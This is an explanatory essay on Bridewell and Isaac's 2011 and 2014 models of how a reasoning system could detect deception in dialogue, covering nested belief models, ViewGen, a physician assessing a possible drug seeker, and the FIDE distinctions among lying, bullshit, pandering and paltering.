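# Bridewell and Isaac's Models of Deception and Mindreading in Dialogue

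## The problem of the believing machine, and the models the authors started from

The simplest way for a computer program to handle what people tell it in conversation is to store every statement as a fact. This works as long as everyone is honest and well informed. If someone lies, the program acts as though the lie were true, and its design gives it no way to detect the lie. Bridewell and Isaac (2011), in *Recognizing Deception*, called such a program a naif and thought that most, if not all, existing frameworks for intelligent systems produced naifs.

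When they wrote their 2011 paper for a symposium on cognitive systems, Will Bridewell, a computer scientist, was working on biomedical informatics at Stanford, and Alistair Isaac, a philosopher, was at the University of Michigan. That paper concerns doctors whose patients may be lying to them. *Mindreading Deception in Dialog* (Isaac and Bridewell, 2014) considers a chat at an office water cooler and distinguishes lying from similar behaviour, such as sincere mistakes. Both papers argue that the listener needs a model of what the speaker believes, what the speaker wants the listener to believe, and whether the speaker has some motive that outranks telling the truth. Both present designs, with examples worked through by hand, and report no running program or experiment.

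The naif's assumption that speakers are sincere also appears in real systems and research. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) cites FIPA-ACL, a standard language in which software agents send one another messages. Under its rules, an agent may "inform" another of something only if it believes it, so every well-formed assertion is sincere by definition, and anyone who wants to model a lie must first relax the rule. Outsiders cannot check compliance, since the rule governs private beliefs. Isaac and Bridewell similarly complained that most research on human dialogue assumed speakers were cooperative and truthful.

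*Mindreading* means attributing beliefs, goals and other mental states to another agent, as when a driver sees a pedestrian staring at a phone and assumes that the pedestrian has not noticed the car. A *nested belief* is a belief about somebody's belief. For example, a doctor may believe that a patient believes the illness is flu. In the paper's notation, this is (B Doctor (B Patient (has-flu Patient))), where B stands for belief and is followed by the believer's name. G marks goals in the same way, and the two can be combined. If the doctor suspects that the patient merely wants the doctor to believe the patient has a headache, the notation is (B Doctor (G Patient (B Doctor (has-headache Patient)))).

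*Abduction* is inference from an observation to an explanation, without proof that the explanation is right. Someone who finds a broken window and a cricket ball on the carpet concludes that children were playing outside. Mindreading from conversation is similar, with the words as the observation and a state of mind as the explanation. The *maxim of quality* is the philosopher Paul Grice's norm that one should say only what one believes to be true. A passer-by who believes the station is to the right but sends a stranger left breaks it. Liars depend on listeners' normal assumption that speakers are following the maxim. In the 2014 paper, the maxim is a goal, written T, that everyone has by default and that other goals can override.

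### ViewGen and default ascription

Bridewell and Isaac drew on ViewGen, a program that Afzal Ballim and Yorick Wilks had developed to track what the parties to a conversation believe, to represent nested beliefs. *Belief Ascription, Metaphor, and Intensional Identification* (Ballim, Wilks and Barnden, 1991) depicts these beliefs in nested boxes, called viewpoints. The outermost viewpoint holds the system's own beliefs. If the system believes John has opinions of his own, its viewpoint contains one for John, which can in turn contain John's picture of a third person. Everything in the inner boxes is still the system's own belief, and the system may be wrong about John.

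ViewGen builds the inner viewpoints only when the conversation requires them. To defend this, Ballim and colleagues ask whether anyone already knows what Gorbachev believes the US president believes about Gaddafi. Most people could work out an answer, but it is hard to believe they already had one stored.

To fill a new viewpoint, ViewGen uses default ascription, assuming that the other agent believes whatever the system believes unless there is explicit evidence to the contrary. Suppose the system, acting as a medical diagnostician, believes that John is six feet tall and not healthy, while John believes he is healthy. To construct John's view of himself, ViewGen tries to copy both of its beliefs into John's viewpoint. It copies the belief about his height, but John's contrary belief blocks the one about his health.

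Checking for literal negation is not enough to block every conflicting belief. A belief that John is healthy should also block a belief that he is sick, and a belief that someone has blue eyes should block a belief that they have green ones. Somebody therefore has to tell the program which descriptions exclude each other. Some beliefs also should not be ascribed to others by default. A person knows how many fillings they have, but should not assume that anyone else does, except their dentist. The same is true of expert knowledge and secrets. ViewGen stores such beliefs in a form that only a suitably qualified believer can evaluate, so ascribing them to everybody else does no harm. Ballim and colleagues left one problem unsolved. If the system derived one belief from another, and John's viewpoint blocks the premise, then the conclusion should not be ascribed to John either, but ViewGen did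 not check for this.

Bridewell and Isaac kept the nesting and the default rule but changed much of the rest. They dropped ViewGen's grouping of beliefs by topic, intending to bring back something richer. They divided each agent model into partitions for beliefs, goals and intentions, and added an abductive reasoner, for which a program called AbRA was the candidate. The rules of inference belong to the principal agent, from whose point of view the whole model is built, and every other agent shares them. The principal agent can therefore simulate another agent's reasoning by running its own rules inside that agent's partition.

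In their smallest example, the principal agent is a doctor whose belief partition contains (sick Patient) and (has-cold Patient). The model of the patient nested inside that partition contains two explicit entries, (has-flu Patient) and (not (has-cold Patient)).

| Proposition | Does the doctor believe it? | Does the doctor think the patient believes it? |
|---|---|---|
| (sick Patient) | Yes, stored | Yes, by default ascription |
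| (has-cold Patient) | Yes, stored | No, the contrary entry blocks it |
| (has-flu Patient) | No | Yes, stored |

So (B Doctor (B Patient (sick Patient))) holds although nobody wrote it down. Without the negative entry (not (has-cold Patient)), the default rule would also attribute to the patient the belief that he has a cold as well as flu, because nothing in the notation marks the two as incompatible. Bridewell and Isaac mention that one could add constraints declaring such pairs mutually exclusive.

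Storing only disagreements keeps the model small, but a doctor modelled this way assumes that the patient shares all of the doctor's knowledge of pharmacology unless some entry prevents it. Neither paper adopts ViewGen's device for handling expert knowledge. However, the 2014 paper lets the modeller mark an agent as ignorant of a particular proposition, which blocks such beliefs one at a time.

### Lies and mistakes in ViewGen

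In the late 1990s, Mark Lee, working with Wilks at the University of Sheffield, extended ViewGen to distinguish lies from honest mistakes. Isaac and Bridewell cite his adaptation as a precedent for their own. The method assumes that a speaker who informs a hearer of something normally believes it and wants the hearer to believe it. When ViewGen receives a statement, it ascribes both attitudes to the speaker unless something blocks the ascription.

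Suppose the system believes that Mark is here, and David tells it that Mark is not here. If the system already holds that David also believes Mark is here, it does not ascribe to him the belief that Mark is away, but it still ascribes to him the goal of making it believe so. It therefore concludes that David wants it to believe something he does not believe himself, which is deception. If the system already holds that David thinks Mark is away, it makes both ascriptions and concludes that David is mistaken.

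The system's verdict depends on what it believed about David's opinion before he spoke. Lee and Wilks recognized that the system usually has a view about Mark but none about David's view of Mark, so it has no way to choose between the two verdicts. They also thought their definition of deception was too strict for all but the simplest cases. Isaac and Bridewell later centred the 2014 paper on the situation the system faces here, in which a hearer believes P and hears someone assert not(P).

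This problem was less pressing for Lee and Wilks, who wanted to work out what a *cooperative* speaker implies without saying it. For that purpose, lies and mistakes are possibilities to eliminate. In their example, the system announces that it has deleted a subdirectory, and a user, Simon, replies that David will be happy. The system knows that the deletion will upset David and that Simon knows this too. If P is the claim that David will be happy, the system can rule out both deception and error when it reaches (B System (B Simon (B System (B Simon not(P))))). This means the system believes Simon is aware that it knows he does not mean what he said. Simon therefore cannot hope to deceive, and he is not mistaken, so the remark must be ironic. Bridewell and Isaac note this emphasis on ruling out deception, and judge that the model would need substantial changes before it could represent how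 a suspected lie affects the listener's own beliefs.

### The alternatives the authors turned down

Bridewell and Isaac explain in their 2011 paper why they did not adopt the established formal theories of how beliefs change. Belief revision studies how a body of beliefs should change when new information conflicts with it. For example, if a database lists a shop as opening at nine and then receives a report that it opens at ten, one of the two times must be given up. The theory can treat some sources as more reliable than others, but somebody has to supply the ratings. Bridewell and Isaac wanted to model a doctor who comes to distrust a speaker *because of what the speaker says*, and belief revision contains no explicit model of the speaker's mind from which to draw that conclusion.

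Dynamic epistemic logic represents several minds at once. It describes an agent's beliefs using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. The agent believes P if P is true in every world compatible with its beliefs. New information removes or reorders worlds, or changes which ones the agent considers possible. Bridewell and Isaac object that much of this work takes announcements to be true. In the simplest version, hearing P removes every world in which P is false, so if P is a lie, the actual world is among those removed.

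That objection does not apply to the whole field. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) gives a dynamic logic in which lying is an action that changes what hearers believe. Some hearers believe whatever they are told, even if their beliefs become contradictory. Others accept only what is consistent with their existing beliefs, or revise those beliefs to fit what they are told. The logic describes a lie's effect on each kind of hearer, but not how to work out from the conversation that the speaker is lying. Bridewell and Isaac's narrower complaint that this tradition had no method of detecting deception therefore still holds.

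Bridewell and Isaac also thought that possible worlds required too much computation. There is some support for this, since twenty independent yes-or-no facts already allow more than a million combinations, before anyone has a belief about anyone else's beliefs. Their own system starts with almost nothing and adds beliefs about other agents only as the dialogue produces them. This is a reasonable design preference, but they give no complexity result to show that it requires less computation, and a logician can keep a possible-worlds model small by leaving out facts that do not matter. Their system also has to handle inheritance, which they call the primary challenge in building it, because a new entry in an inner partition can cancel a belief that the agent would otherwise have inherited.

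The closest existing work on the subject itself came from Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2010), in *A logical account of lying*, who defined lying, bullshit and deception in modal logic, the family of logics with operators for notions such as belief. Four years later Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, set out a fuller system with operators for belief (B), intention (I) and communication (C). In Bridewell and Isaac's bracket style, with ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", speaker *a* lies to hearer *b* about a sentence σ when:

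(C a b σ) ∧ (B a ¬σ) ∧ (I a (B b σ))

That is, *a* communicates σ to *b*, believes σ to be false, and intends *b* to believe it. Whether σ really is false makes no difference. A speaker who says what they believe to be untrue, and turns out to be right by accident, has still lied. Bullshit, a category the definition borrows from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is:

(C a b σ) ∧ ¬(B a σ) ∧ ¬(B a ¬σ)

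Here *a* communicates σ while believing neither σ nor its negation. Sakama and colleagues give the example of a financial consultant, paid by the hour, who recommends buying shares with no view on whether they are a good idea. The definition has no intention clause, because the consultant may not care whether the client is persuaded, as long as the client thinks the advice is expert. If the speaker wants the hearer to believe σ, Sakama and colleagues call it intentional bullshit.

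From these definitions Sakama and colleagues prove that any statement made with the intention that the hearer believe it is sincere, a lie, or intentional bullshit, because the speaker believes σ, believes ¬σ, or believes neither, and the axioms rule out believing both. The theorem is of limited use to a hearer, who can observe only the (C a b σ) part of either formula, which is the same in all three cases. Bridewell and Isaac saw this gap in the 2010 version, which they described as limited to static definitions. In the 2014 paper, Sakama and colleagues still leave the detection of dishonest agents to later research. The computational work they point to is about producing dishonesty. In *Dishonest Reasoning by Abduction*, Sakama uses abductive logic programming to characterise how an agent can lie, bullshit or withhold information to mislead another's reasoning. Isaac and Bridewell also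 objected to the intention clause, which philosophers dispute.

The 2014 system did add distinctions, including a second kind of lie in which *a* intends *b* to believe only that *a* believes σ. For example, a crime boss who knows that one of his men is an undercover agent tells that man there are no informants in the organisation. He cannot expect the agent to believe this, but he can hope the agent will think he believes it. Withholding information became a separate category, and what the 2010 paper had called deception reappeared, roughly, as the half-truth. A suitor tells a half-truth, for example, when he tells his girlfriend that he has a permanent job but leaves out that the company is nearly bankrupt.

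Sakama and colleagues also concede that their use of possible worlds makes their agents believe every logical consequence of what they believe, which no person does. They observe that FIDE, the framework in Isaac and Bridewell's 2014 paper, addresses the hearer's side of the problem, which they had not studied, and that it is not based on a formal logic. Both remarks are fair. Without a formal logic, Isaac and Bridewell have to argue for their distinctions case by case, whereas Sakama and colleagues can prove that no statement is both a lie and bullshit.

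## The 2011 model: a doctor who comes to doubt a patient

Bridewell and Isaac built their first model around a conversation familiar to emergency doctors. A patient comes in with a terrible headache, and the doctor asks whether he has tried a pain reliever like Tylenol. The patient says he is allergic to Tylenol and adds that Vicodin really helped last time. Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen (paracetamol), and Vicodin combines acetaminophen with the narcotic hydrocodone. Someone allergic to Tylenol should not do well on Vicodin, which people also misuse, so the patient may be lying to get it.

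### What the physician's mind contains

The physician is the principal agent. Her mind holds a model of herself and, if she needs one, a model of the patient. Each model has partitions for beliefs (what the agent takes to be true), goals (outcomes it wants), and intentions (actions it may take to reach them). An entry's meaning depends on its partition. In the goal partition, (treated Patient) means that the physician wants to treat the patient; in the belief partition, it would mean that she thinks she already has.

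Each entry also has tags for its source and its entrenchment, which is how firmly the agent holds it. Bridewell and Isaac say little about these tags and omit them from their diagrams. A working system would need at least the source tag, because a physician who stops trusting a patient has to find every belief based on what the patient said.

A further model can be attached to the patient's goal partition to represent what he wants the physician to think. This third layer lets her represent a suspected lie. The letter I marks intentions and G marks goals, so (B Physician (G Patient (I Physician (give Patient vicodin)))) means she thinks he wants her to intend to give him Vicodin.

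Bridewell and Isaac borrow their definition of lying from Frederick Schauer and Richard Zeckhauser. Under this definition, a speaker lies when they intend to deceive, say something false, and cause the listener to believe something false. This is narrower than the definition Sakama and colleagues use, which counts a statement as a lie even if it turns out to be true. Read literally, Schauer and Zeckhauser's definition also excludes any lie that the listener sees through. These restrictions have little effect on the model, because it tracks only what the physician believes about the patient.

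### The naive physician and the sceptical one

Bridewell and Isaac first analyze the dialogue using two physicians they consider unrealistic. The naive physician takes every statement as true, so she needs no model of the patient. After his first two answers, she believes (has-headache Patient) and (allergic Patient tylenol), and she has the goal (treated Patient). When he mentions Vicodin, she adds the belief (effective Patient vicodin) and forms the intention (give Patient vicodin). She then infers (allergic Patient vicodin) from what she knows about the ingredients.

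Bridewell and Isaac treat this last belief as contradicting the belief that Vicodin is effective. The two beliefs are logically compatible, since a drug can cure a headache and also cause a rash. To derive a contradiction, a program would need an extra rule that a drug is not effective for anyone allergic to it.

The naive physician can still avoid doing harm by dropping her intention to give Vicodin and suggesting ibuprofen. But this deals only with a conflict between facts about drugs. She has no beliefs about what the patient thinks or wants, so she cannot ask why he said what he did.

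The sceptical physician never accepts the patient's statements without question, perhaps because a nurse has warned her that he is a known addict who often comes in for narcotics. She records each statement as something he wants her to believe. Her own belief partition stays empty, and she keeps the goal of treating him.

She can still reason about the statements, because the nested model of herself uses the same inference rules and inherits her goal of treating the patient. She simulates a doctor who believes all three claims and finds that this doctor would decide to give Vicodin. She can therefore see what the patient is leading her to decide without forming the intention herself. If she continues the simulation, the imagined doctor also infers the allergy to Vicodin, so the contradiction arises in the simulation instead of among her own beliefs. She then has to decide which of the claims,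 if any, to accept.

Because the doctor keeps a separate model of the patient's beliefs, she can also reach a kinder interpretation. If his records show that he has taken acetaminophen without complications, she might infer that he is confused about his allergy.

### From trust to suspicion

Most people are somewhere in between. They trust others until something goes wrong. Bridewell and Isaac therefore start again with the naive physician, at the moment she finds the contradiction. She could remove one of the conflicting beliefs, change her intention, or treat the patient as deceptive. She takes the last option only if two conditions both hold:

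1. There is a contradiction in an agent's beliefs. Here the beliefs are the physician's own, which she acquired by trusting the patient.
2. The speaker may have an ulterior motive, which is the case if one can explain the speaker's statements "with multiple, unrelated goals".

The second condition holds because Vicodin and Tylenol both relieve pain, but only Vicodin intoxicates. The request therefore makes sense whether the patient's goal is to relieve pain or to get high.

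Bridewell and Isaac do not let the second condition trigger suspicion by itself, since a physician who suspected everyone with a possible motive would seem paranoid. Fischer, McKinlay and colleagues (2017) found similar restraint in real doctors. In *Physician assessments of drug seeking behavior*, they showed 192 primary care physicians videos of actors playing a patient with sciatica. When the patient mentioned that a spouse's leftover oxycodone had worked well, 21% of the physicians listed drug seeking as a possible diagnosis, compared with 3% when the patient asked only for help with the pain. In follow-up interviews about the oxycodone request, 52 physicians brought up drug seeking, but only two of them thought it the most likely explanation. The most common reason the others gave for doubting it was that the patient seemed truthful and the story fitted. Like the model's physician, they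 noticed the possible motive but wanted something wrong with the story before acting on it.

Once both conditions hold, the physician moves everything that rests on the suspected lies out of her own partitions and into the nested model. Her goal of treating the patient stays in her own partitions because it comes from her role as his doctor, not from anything he said. She can then infer his motive, (B Physician (G Patient (intoxicated Patient))). Next she can remove inferred beliefs that contradict the ones he stated, which eliminates the Vicodin allergy. Finally, she might conclude that he is a drug seeker and decide to recommend a rehab clinic as a new way of treating him.

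| Entry | Before the shift | After the shift | After she responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache, Tylenol allergy, Vicodin effective | Her beliefs | What he wants her to believe | What he wants her to believe |
| Vicodin allergy | Her belief | In the nested model with the rest | Gone |
| Give Vicodin | Her intention | What he wants her to intend | What he wants her to intend |
| Treat the patient | Her goal | Her goal | Her goal |
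| Intoxication | Absent | His goal | His goal |
| Patient is a drug seeker | Absent | Absent | Her belief |
| Recommend rehab | Absent | Absent | Her intention |

The physician gets no new evidence during this process. She becomes suspicious partly because the patient *could* want to get high, and once suspicious, she infers that he *does*.

However, she only stops taking his word for the headache and does not conclude that it is fake. Isaac and Bridewell state explicitly in 2014 that a patient who wants Vicodin for illicit purposes may also be in severe pain. They add that the physician can judge the request deceptive without knowing the exact motive, and that how much more she should ask depends on where she works. An emergency doctor can turn a liar away. A general practitioner may need to know whether the patient plans to sell the pills or is addicted to them, because an addict should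 get a referral for treatment.

### The same contradiction without a narcotic

Now suppose the patient says he is allergic to Advil but that Motrin really helped last time. Both are brands of ibuprofen, so the physician finds the same kind of contradiction as before, and the first condition holds. The second does not, because neither drug contains a narcotic or anything else with a recreational use that would suggest an ulterior motive. The physician can therefore conclude that he has a false belief. He may have misremembered an earlier reaction or mixed up the names.

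The model does not cover what she should do next. In a later article, *Reasoning About Deceit*, Bridewell and Isaac recommend clarification or education when the listener cannot infer an ulterior motive. Here, the physician could tell the patient that the two drugs are the same and ask what happened when he took Advil.

The 2011 paper also describes a patient who is ignorant rather than mistaken. When the physician asks whether he is allergic to ibuprofen, he says yes because he does not know what ibuprofen is and is embarrassed to ask. He says something he does not believe, but he is not trying to get a drug. Bridewell and Isaac think their framework can represent the difference between ignorance and false belief, but that the physician may need to cross-check statements or ask more pointed questions to tell them apart in conversation.

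### A caretaker with no visible motive

The paper's hardest case is Münchausen by proxy, in which a caretaker invents or induces illness in someone under their care, usually a child. In the example, a mother tells the physician that her daughter has chronic sinus problems, headaches and constant drainage, has seen three doctors, and has had sinus surgery twice. The physician examines the girl and finds nothing wrong, but the mother insists the symptoms are always there and asks for an X-ray.

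The examination has contradicted the mother's statements, so the physician moves the sinusitis, the headaches and the drainage into the nested model of what the mother wants her to believe. She records in her own belief partition that the girl is healthy and has none of these problems. She still believes that the girl has had repeated examinations and surgery, although the mother is the only source for this in the dialogue. She also moves the intention to order an X-ray, since it makes no sense for a healthy patient.

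The result resembles the model of the drug seeker, but the physician can't yet conclude that the mother is being deceptive, because the physician has two conflicting sources and no ulterior motive to attribute to her. Nested agents in the 2011 model can inherit goals as well as beliefs, so the mother inherits the physician's goal that the girl be healthy. In the 2014 version, nested agents no longer inherit goals.

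The physician can still infer that the mother wants an unnecessary X-ray, (B Physician (G Caretaker (order-unnecessary-test x-ray Patient))), because the girl is healthy, the mother intends to keep insisting that she is not, and the mother wants an X-ray. This inference doesn't require judging whether the mother is honest. A caretaker who wants unnecessary tests on a child may have Münchausen by proxy, and if the physician makes that diagnosis, she can then conclude that the mother was deceiving her. The order is the reverse of the Vicodin case, where suspecting deception led to the diagnosis. The mother's underlying motive remains unknown.

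Three years later, the authors still listed this case among those "which we cannot yet fully characterize". They wrote that there appears to be an ulterior motive, but that there is no theory of what it is and the caretakers themselves lack access to it.

Medicine has partly moved away from the question of motive. Capasso, Costanza and colleagues (2025), in *When Care Becomes Abuse*, note that the current psychiatric diagnosis, factitious disorder imposed on another, emphasises deception without external incentives. Looking for a rival goal such as drugs or money, which exposed the Vicodin patient, would therefore find nothing. Focardi, Guerini and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Child Abuse*, describe how paediatricians adopted the term "medical child abuse" to emphasise harm to the child, after critics objected that the parent's psychology was difficult to prove. The 2011 inference resembles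 this approach in one respect: it relies on the test being unnecessary, not on the mother's reasons for wanting it.

That inference is still risky. An examination cannot rule out headaches that come and go, and the parent of a child with migraine might well insist on another test. Focardi and colleagues put the incidence of medical child abuse at 0.5 to 2 per 100,000 children a year. Among 816 suspected cases of child maltreatment at a hospital in Florence, they found only eight cases of medical child abuse and classified just one as definitive. One of the eight children really did have migraine. If, for illustration, one honest parent in a thousand argues with a normal examination in a given year, these parents would outnumber the abusers by about fifty to one, even at the higher incidence. Bridewell and Isaac acknowledge that false accusations have serious consequences, but nothing in the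 model makes the physician more cautious because of them.

### False alarms and misses

Bridewell and Isaac do not test their two conditions on an honest patient who asks for Vicodin. Such a patient might be a man who once felt sick after taking Tylenol and decided he was allergic to it. A dentist later gave him Vicodin, which worked, and he never learned what was in it. He now has a headache and says exactly what the patient in the example says. The physician finds the same contradiction, and Vicodin is still a narcotic, so both conditions hold. If she continues as in the example, she will infer that he wants to get high and will recommend rehab.

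Many patients know this little about their painkillers. Fosnocht, Taylor and Caravati surveyed 1,009 emergency patients for *Emergency department patient knowledge concerning acetaminophen (paracetamol) in over-the-counter and prescription analgesics*. They found that 49% did not know whether Tylenol contained acetaminophen, and between 66% and 90% did not know whether Vicodin, Motrin, Advil and several other products did. In a smaller survey of people in an emergency waiting room, *Knowledge about acetaminophen toxicity among emergency department* (2002), only 6% identified Vicodin as containing acetaminophen. Respondents most often picked Motrin, which contains none. Mitchell, Rathi and colleagues surveyed 765 outpatients in Vancouver for *Public awareness of acetaminophen and risks of drug induced liver injury* (2020) and found that 58% did not know that extra-strength acetaminophen was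 the same drug in a larger dose.

This weakens the contradiction as evidence of lying. A drug seeker who knew what was in Vicodin would have claimed a different allergy, so the contradiction mainly suggests that the speaker does not know the ingredients, and many honest patients do not know them either. The second condition also fails to separate drug seekers from honest patients, because it depends on the drug and every patient who asks for Vicodin meets it.

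In their defence, Bridewell and Isaac call the possible motive a heuristic, and its immediate effect is only to make the physician sceptical. Setting a patient's claims aside for a while does him little harm. The harm comes if she goes on to conclude that he is a drug seeker, and they say only that she *might*. But they give no rule for when she should stop short of that conclusion. She could ask the patient whether he knows that Vicodin contains acetaminophen. Bridewell and Isaac recommend pointed questions of this kind for separating ignorance from false belief, but they do not include one in the Vicodin example.

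The rule also misses liars whose stories are consistent. If the patient had claimed an allergy to ibuprofen, nothing he said would have conflicted with his request for Vicodin, and the physician would have kept trusting him. A contradiction can also come from an examination, as in the Münchausen case, but an emergency doctor cannot examine a headache in the same way. Known drug seekers often reveal little. *How Frequently are "Classic" Drug-Seeking Behaviors Used by Drug-Seeking Patients* (2012) reviewed 2,486 emergency visits by 178 such patients and found that they asked for a drug by name on only 15% of visits and complained of headache on 22%.

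The patient in the Vicodin dialogue requests a medication by name and reports being allergic to non-narcotic drugs. Both behaviors were more common among patients who had filled prescriptions from eight or more providers within a year than among other patients, according to Boston University's *Patients Who ‘Doctor Shop’ for Opioids*. The 2011 rule tests only for a contradiction and a possible motive, so neither detail affects its result.

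The rule also doesn't account for how common drug seeking is. In *Clinician impression versus prescription drug monitoring program criteria* (2013), 38 emergency clinicians judged whether patients with back pain, dental pain or headache were seeking drugs. The researchers compared these judgements with prescription records, counting as a drug seeker anyone who had received at least four opioid prescriptions from at least four providers in the past year. This standard is imperfect because some people with chronic pain see many doctors. By this measure, the clinicians identified 63% of the drug seekers and correctly cleared 73% of the other patients, but only 41% of the patients they suspected met the definition.

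Those figures imply that about 23% of the patients were drug seekers. Boston University reports a share of about 12% under its stricter definition. At that share, clinicians with the same accuracy who saw 1,000 patients would correctly suspect about 76 of the 120 drug seekers and wrongly suspect about 240 of the other patients, so only 24% of their suspicions would be right. The physician in the 2011 model would reach the same conclusion in either population because her rule doesn't include probabilities.

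Nobody could measure the rule's error rate in 2011 because there was no program to test. Bridewell and Isaac listed implementation among "the obvious next steps", along with a working inference system for the framework. They also wanted a formal theory of deception that would help detect deception and distinguish it from false belief and ignorance.

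## The 2014 framework: telling lies from mistakes, bullshit, pandering and paltering

Isaac and Bridewell returned to that distinction in 2014 with an example of a conversation at an office water cooler. Jones mentions hearing that Smith is about to become a vice-president. Pratt replies that this is what Smith gets for sucking up to their boss, old man Bartleby. Jones believes P, the proposition that Smith's promotion was based on merit, and has just heard Pratt assert not(P). The analysis doesn't depend on whether P is true, since Jones has only his own beliefs to work from.

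What Jones should do next depends on why Pratt said it. If Pratt has misread some conversations between Smith and Bartleby, Jones can offer him evidence that Smith deserved the job. If Pratt already knows that Smith deserved it and is lying, evidence is pointless, and Jones needs to find out what Pratt wants. Jones's response also depends on Pratt's rank. If they are peers, Jones can ignore Pratt once he sees an ulterior motive. If Pratt is his superior, a lie might mean that Pratt wants flattery himself, or that he expects Jones to keep quiet when the promotion comes up at a staff meeting.

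### Seven readings of one remark

On three of the paper's seven readings, Pratt has no ulterior motive. In *false belief*, he sincerely thinks flattery got Smith the job. In *ignorance*, he has no firm view. Isaac and Bridewell imagine that he is ashamed of not knowing the full story and says something provocative to find out what Jones thinks. *Misspeaking* is a slip. They give no example, but Pratt might know that Smith earned his promotion and say "Smith" when he means Smythe.

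The other four readings involve an ulterior motive. If Pratt is *lying*, he knows that Smith earned the promotion and says otherwise, perhaps to start a rivalry between Smith and Jones that would help his own chances. If he is talking *bullshit*, he neither knows nor cares whether Smith earned it. He may want to seem informed about office politics, or he may enjoy arguing. Educating him would achieve little, because he is only trying to keep his story consistent. If he is *pandering*, he thinks Jones is jealous of Smith and says what Jones would like to hear, so that Jones will think better of him. If he is *paltering*, he is misleading Jones with the truth. He knows that Smith earned the promotion and that Smith often flatters Bartleby, and he mentions the flattery so that Jones will draw the wrong conclusion.

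Isaac and Bridewell classify these cases by whether Jones thinks Pratt has an ulterior motive and by what Jones thinks Pratt believes about P. The notation ig(P) means that Pratt does not know whether P is true and is aware of not knowing.

| What Jones thinks Pratt believes | Ulterior motive | No ulterior motive |
|---|---|---|
| P | Lying | Misspeaking |
| ig(P) | Bullshit | Ignorance |
| not(P) | Paltering | False belief |

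Their own table has nine rows because it also records what Pratt thinks Jones believes. This affects only pandering, which becomes possible anywhere in the ulterior-motive column if Pratt thinks Jones believes not(P). Pandering can therefore overlap with the other kinds. If Pratt knows Smith earned the job but tells a jealous Jones the opposite to please him, Pratt is both lying and pandering.

### What FIDE contains

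To represent these distinctions, Isaac and Bridewell introduced FIDE, the Framework for Identifying Deceptive Entities. It keeps the nested models and shared rules of inference from 2011, but drops the partition for intentions and the inheritance of goals. Dropping the inheritance of goals is sensible, since Jones can assume that Pratt knows who Bartleby is but not that Pratt shares Jones's goals.

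In 2011, Bridewell and Isaac described an ignorant agent as one who believes neither a proposition nor its negation. But under default ascription, if Jones leaves P out of Pratt's belief partition, Pratt inherits it, so ignorance needs its own entry. Suppose Jones knows that Pratt was away last month and that Pratt has no inside knowledge of the promotion. Jones's model then contains (B Jones P) and (B Jones (B Pratt ig(P))). FIDE treats ig(P) like a negation, so the second entry stops Pratt from inheriting P.

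The maxim of quality, T, is the paper's only example of an *ethical goal*, FIDE's term for a default that an ordinary goal can override. Isaac and Bridewell hoped to add Grice's other maxims later, and perhaps norms against theft and murder.

When Pratt ranks some goal X above T, his goal partition contains defeat(X, T). From Jones's point of view, this is (B Jones (G Pratt defeat(X, T))), and X is an ulterior motive. Pratt can then violate T for the sake of X, but X is an ulterior motive even if he never needs to. For example, if X is sowing strife in the office and a true piece of gossip will do it, he can pursue X without saying anything he disbelieves. Ulterior motives are usually secret, but they don't have to be.

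### The nested models

Isaac and Bridewell draw diagrams for false belief, lying and pandering. For false belief, Jones needs a model of himself and a model of Pratt:

(B Jones P)

(B Jones (B Pratt not(P)))

For lying, he also needs the third layer from the 2011 model, which holds what Pratt wants him to think:

(B Jones P)

(B Jones (B Pratt P))

(B Jones (G Pratt (B Jones not(P))))

Jones does not have to store the second line, because Pratt inherits P. If X is the goal in the third line, Isaac and Bridewell hold that (B Jones (G Pratt defeat(X, T))) follows, since X gives Pratt a reason to say things he does not believe, whether or not he says them. This inference seems too quick, because Pratt might want Jones to think badly of Smith and still refuse to lie about him, which would mean that T outranks X. Jones has evidence that X outranks T only once Pratt asserts not(P) while believing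 P, and none of the diagrams shows what Pratt said.

Pandering adds a fourth model:

(B Jones (B Pratt (G Jones (B Pratt not(P)))))

In words, Jones believes that Pratt believes that Jones wants Pratt to believe not(P). Isaac and Bridewell give the example of a politician who tells a fundraising rally in Detroit that Michigan has beautiful trees. He is pandering if he says it because he thinks the audience wants him to believe it, even if he and everyone else there find the trees beautiful.

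This diagram does not match the paper's table. In the table, Pratt can pander only if he thinks Jones believes not(P), but in the diagram, Pratt's model of Jones inherits P, so Pratt thinks Jones believes the promotion was earned. The diagram gives the better account, because someone who tells a novelist that her weak book is wonderful may know that she has doubts about it and would like to hear otherwise.

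Isaac and Bridewell find no comparable structure for bullshit. Jones can record (B Jones (B Pratt ig(P))) and (B Jones (G Pratt defeat(X, T))), but X could be almost anything. A program could look for the structure of a lie like the one in the diagram, where the speaker wants to change the hearer's beliefs, or of pandering, where the speaker responds to what he thinks the hearer wants.

Bridewell and Isaac's 2011 paper contains a possible candidate. Drawing on Harry Frankfurt, they wrote that bullshitters intend to hide their lack of concern for the truth. One could approximate this as (B Jones (G Pratt (B Jones (B Pratt not(P))))), meaning that Pratt wants Jones to think Pratt believes what he says. But most liars want that too, and so does a colleague embarrassed about his ignorance.

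The link between bullshit and ig(P) is also narrower than Frankfurt's idea. Frankfurt calls indifference to how things really are the essence of bullshit, as quoted in Reitsma's *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation* (2025). A salesman reciting a script may know that one line is false. If he would have recited it whether or not it was true, he is indifferent in Frankfurt's sense, but the table classifies him as a liar.

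### Does a liar have to intend to deceive?

Sakama and colleagues' definition of lying and the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) both require the speaker to intend the person addressed to believe the statement. The lying diagram fits the traditional definition, but Isaac and Bridewell regard it as a special case, because a speaker might instead want to deceive an eavesdropper.

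The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case of this kind. Mickey and Danny both believe that the FBI is monitoring their phone call. To mislead the agents, Mickey tells Danny that the pick-up is at midnight tomorrow. Under the traditional definition, Mickey has not lied to Danny, because he is not trying to convince him, or to the agents, because he is not addressing them. Those who think that lying requires an intention to deceive can easily reply by allowing the intended victim to be anyone the speaker believes is listening.

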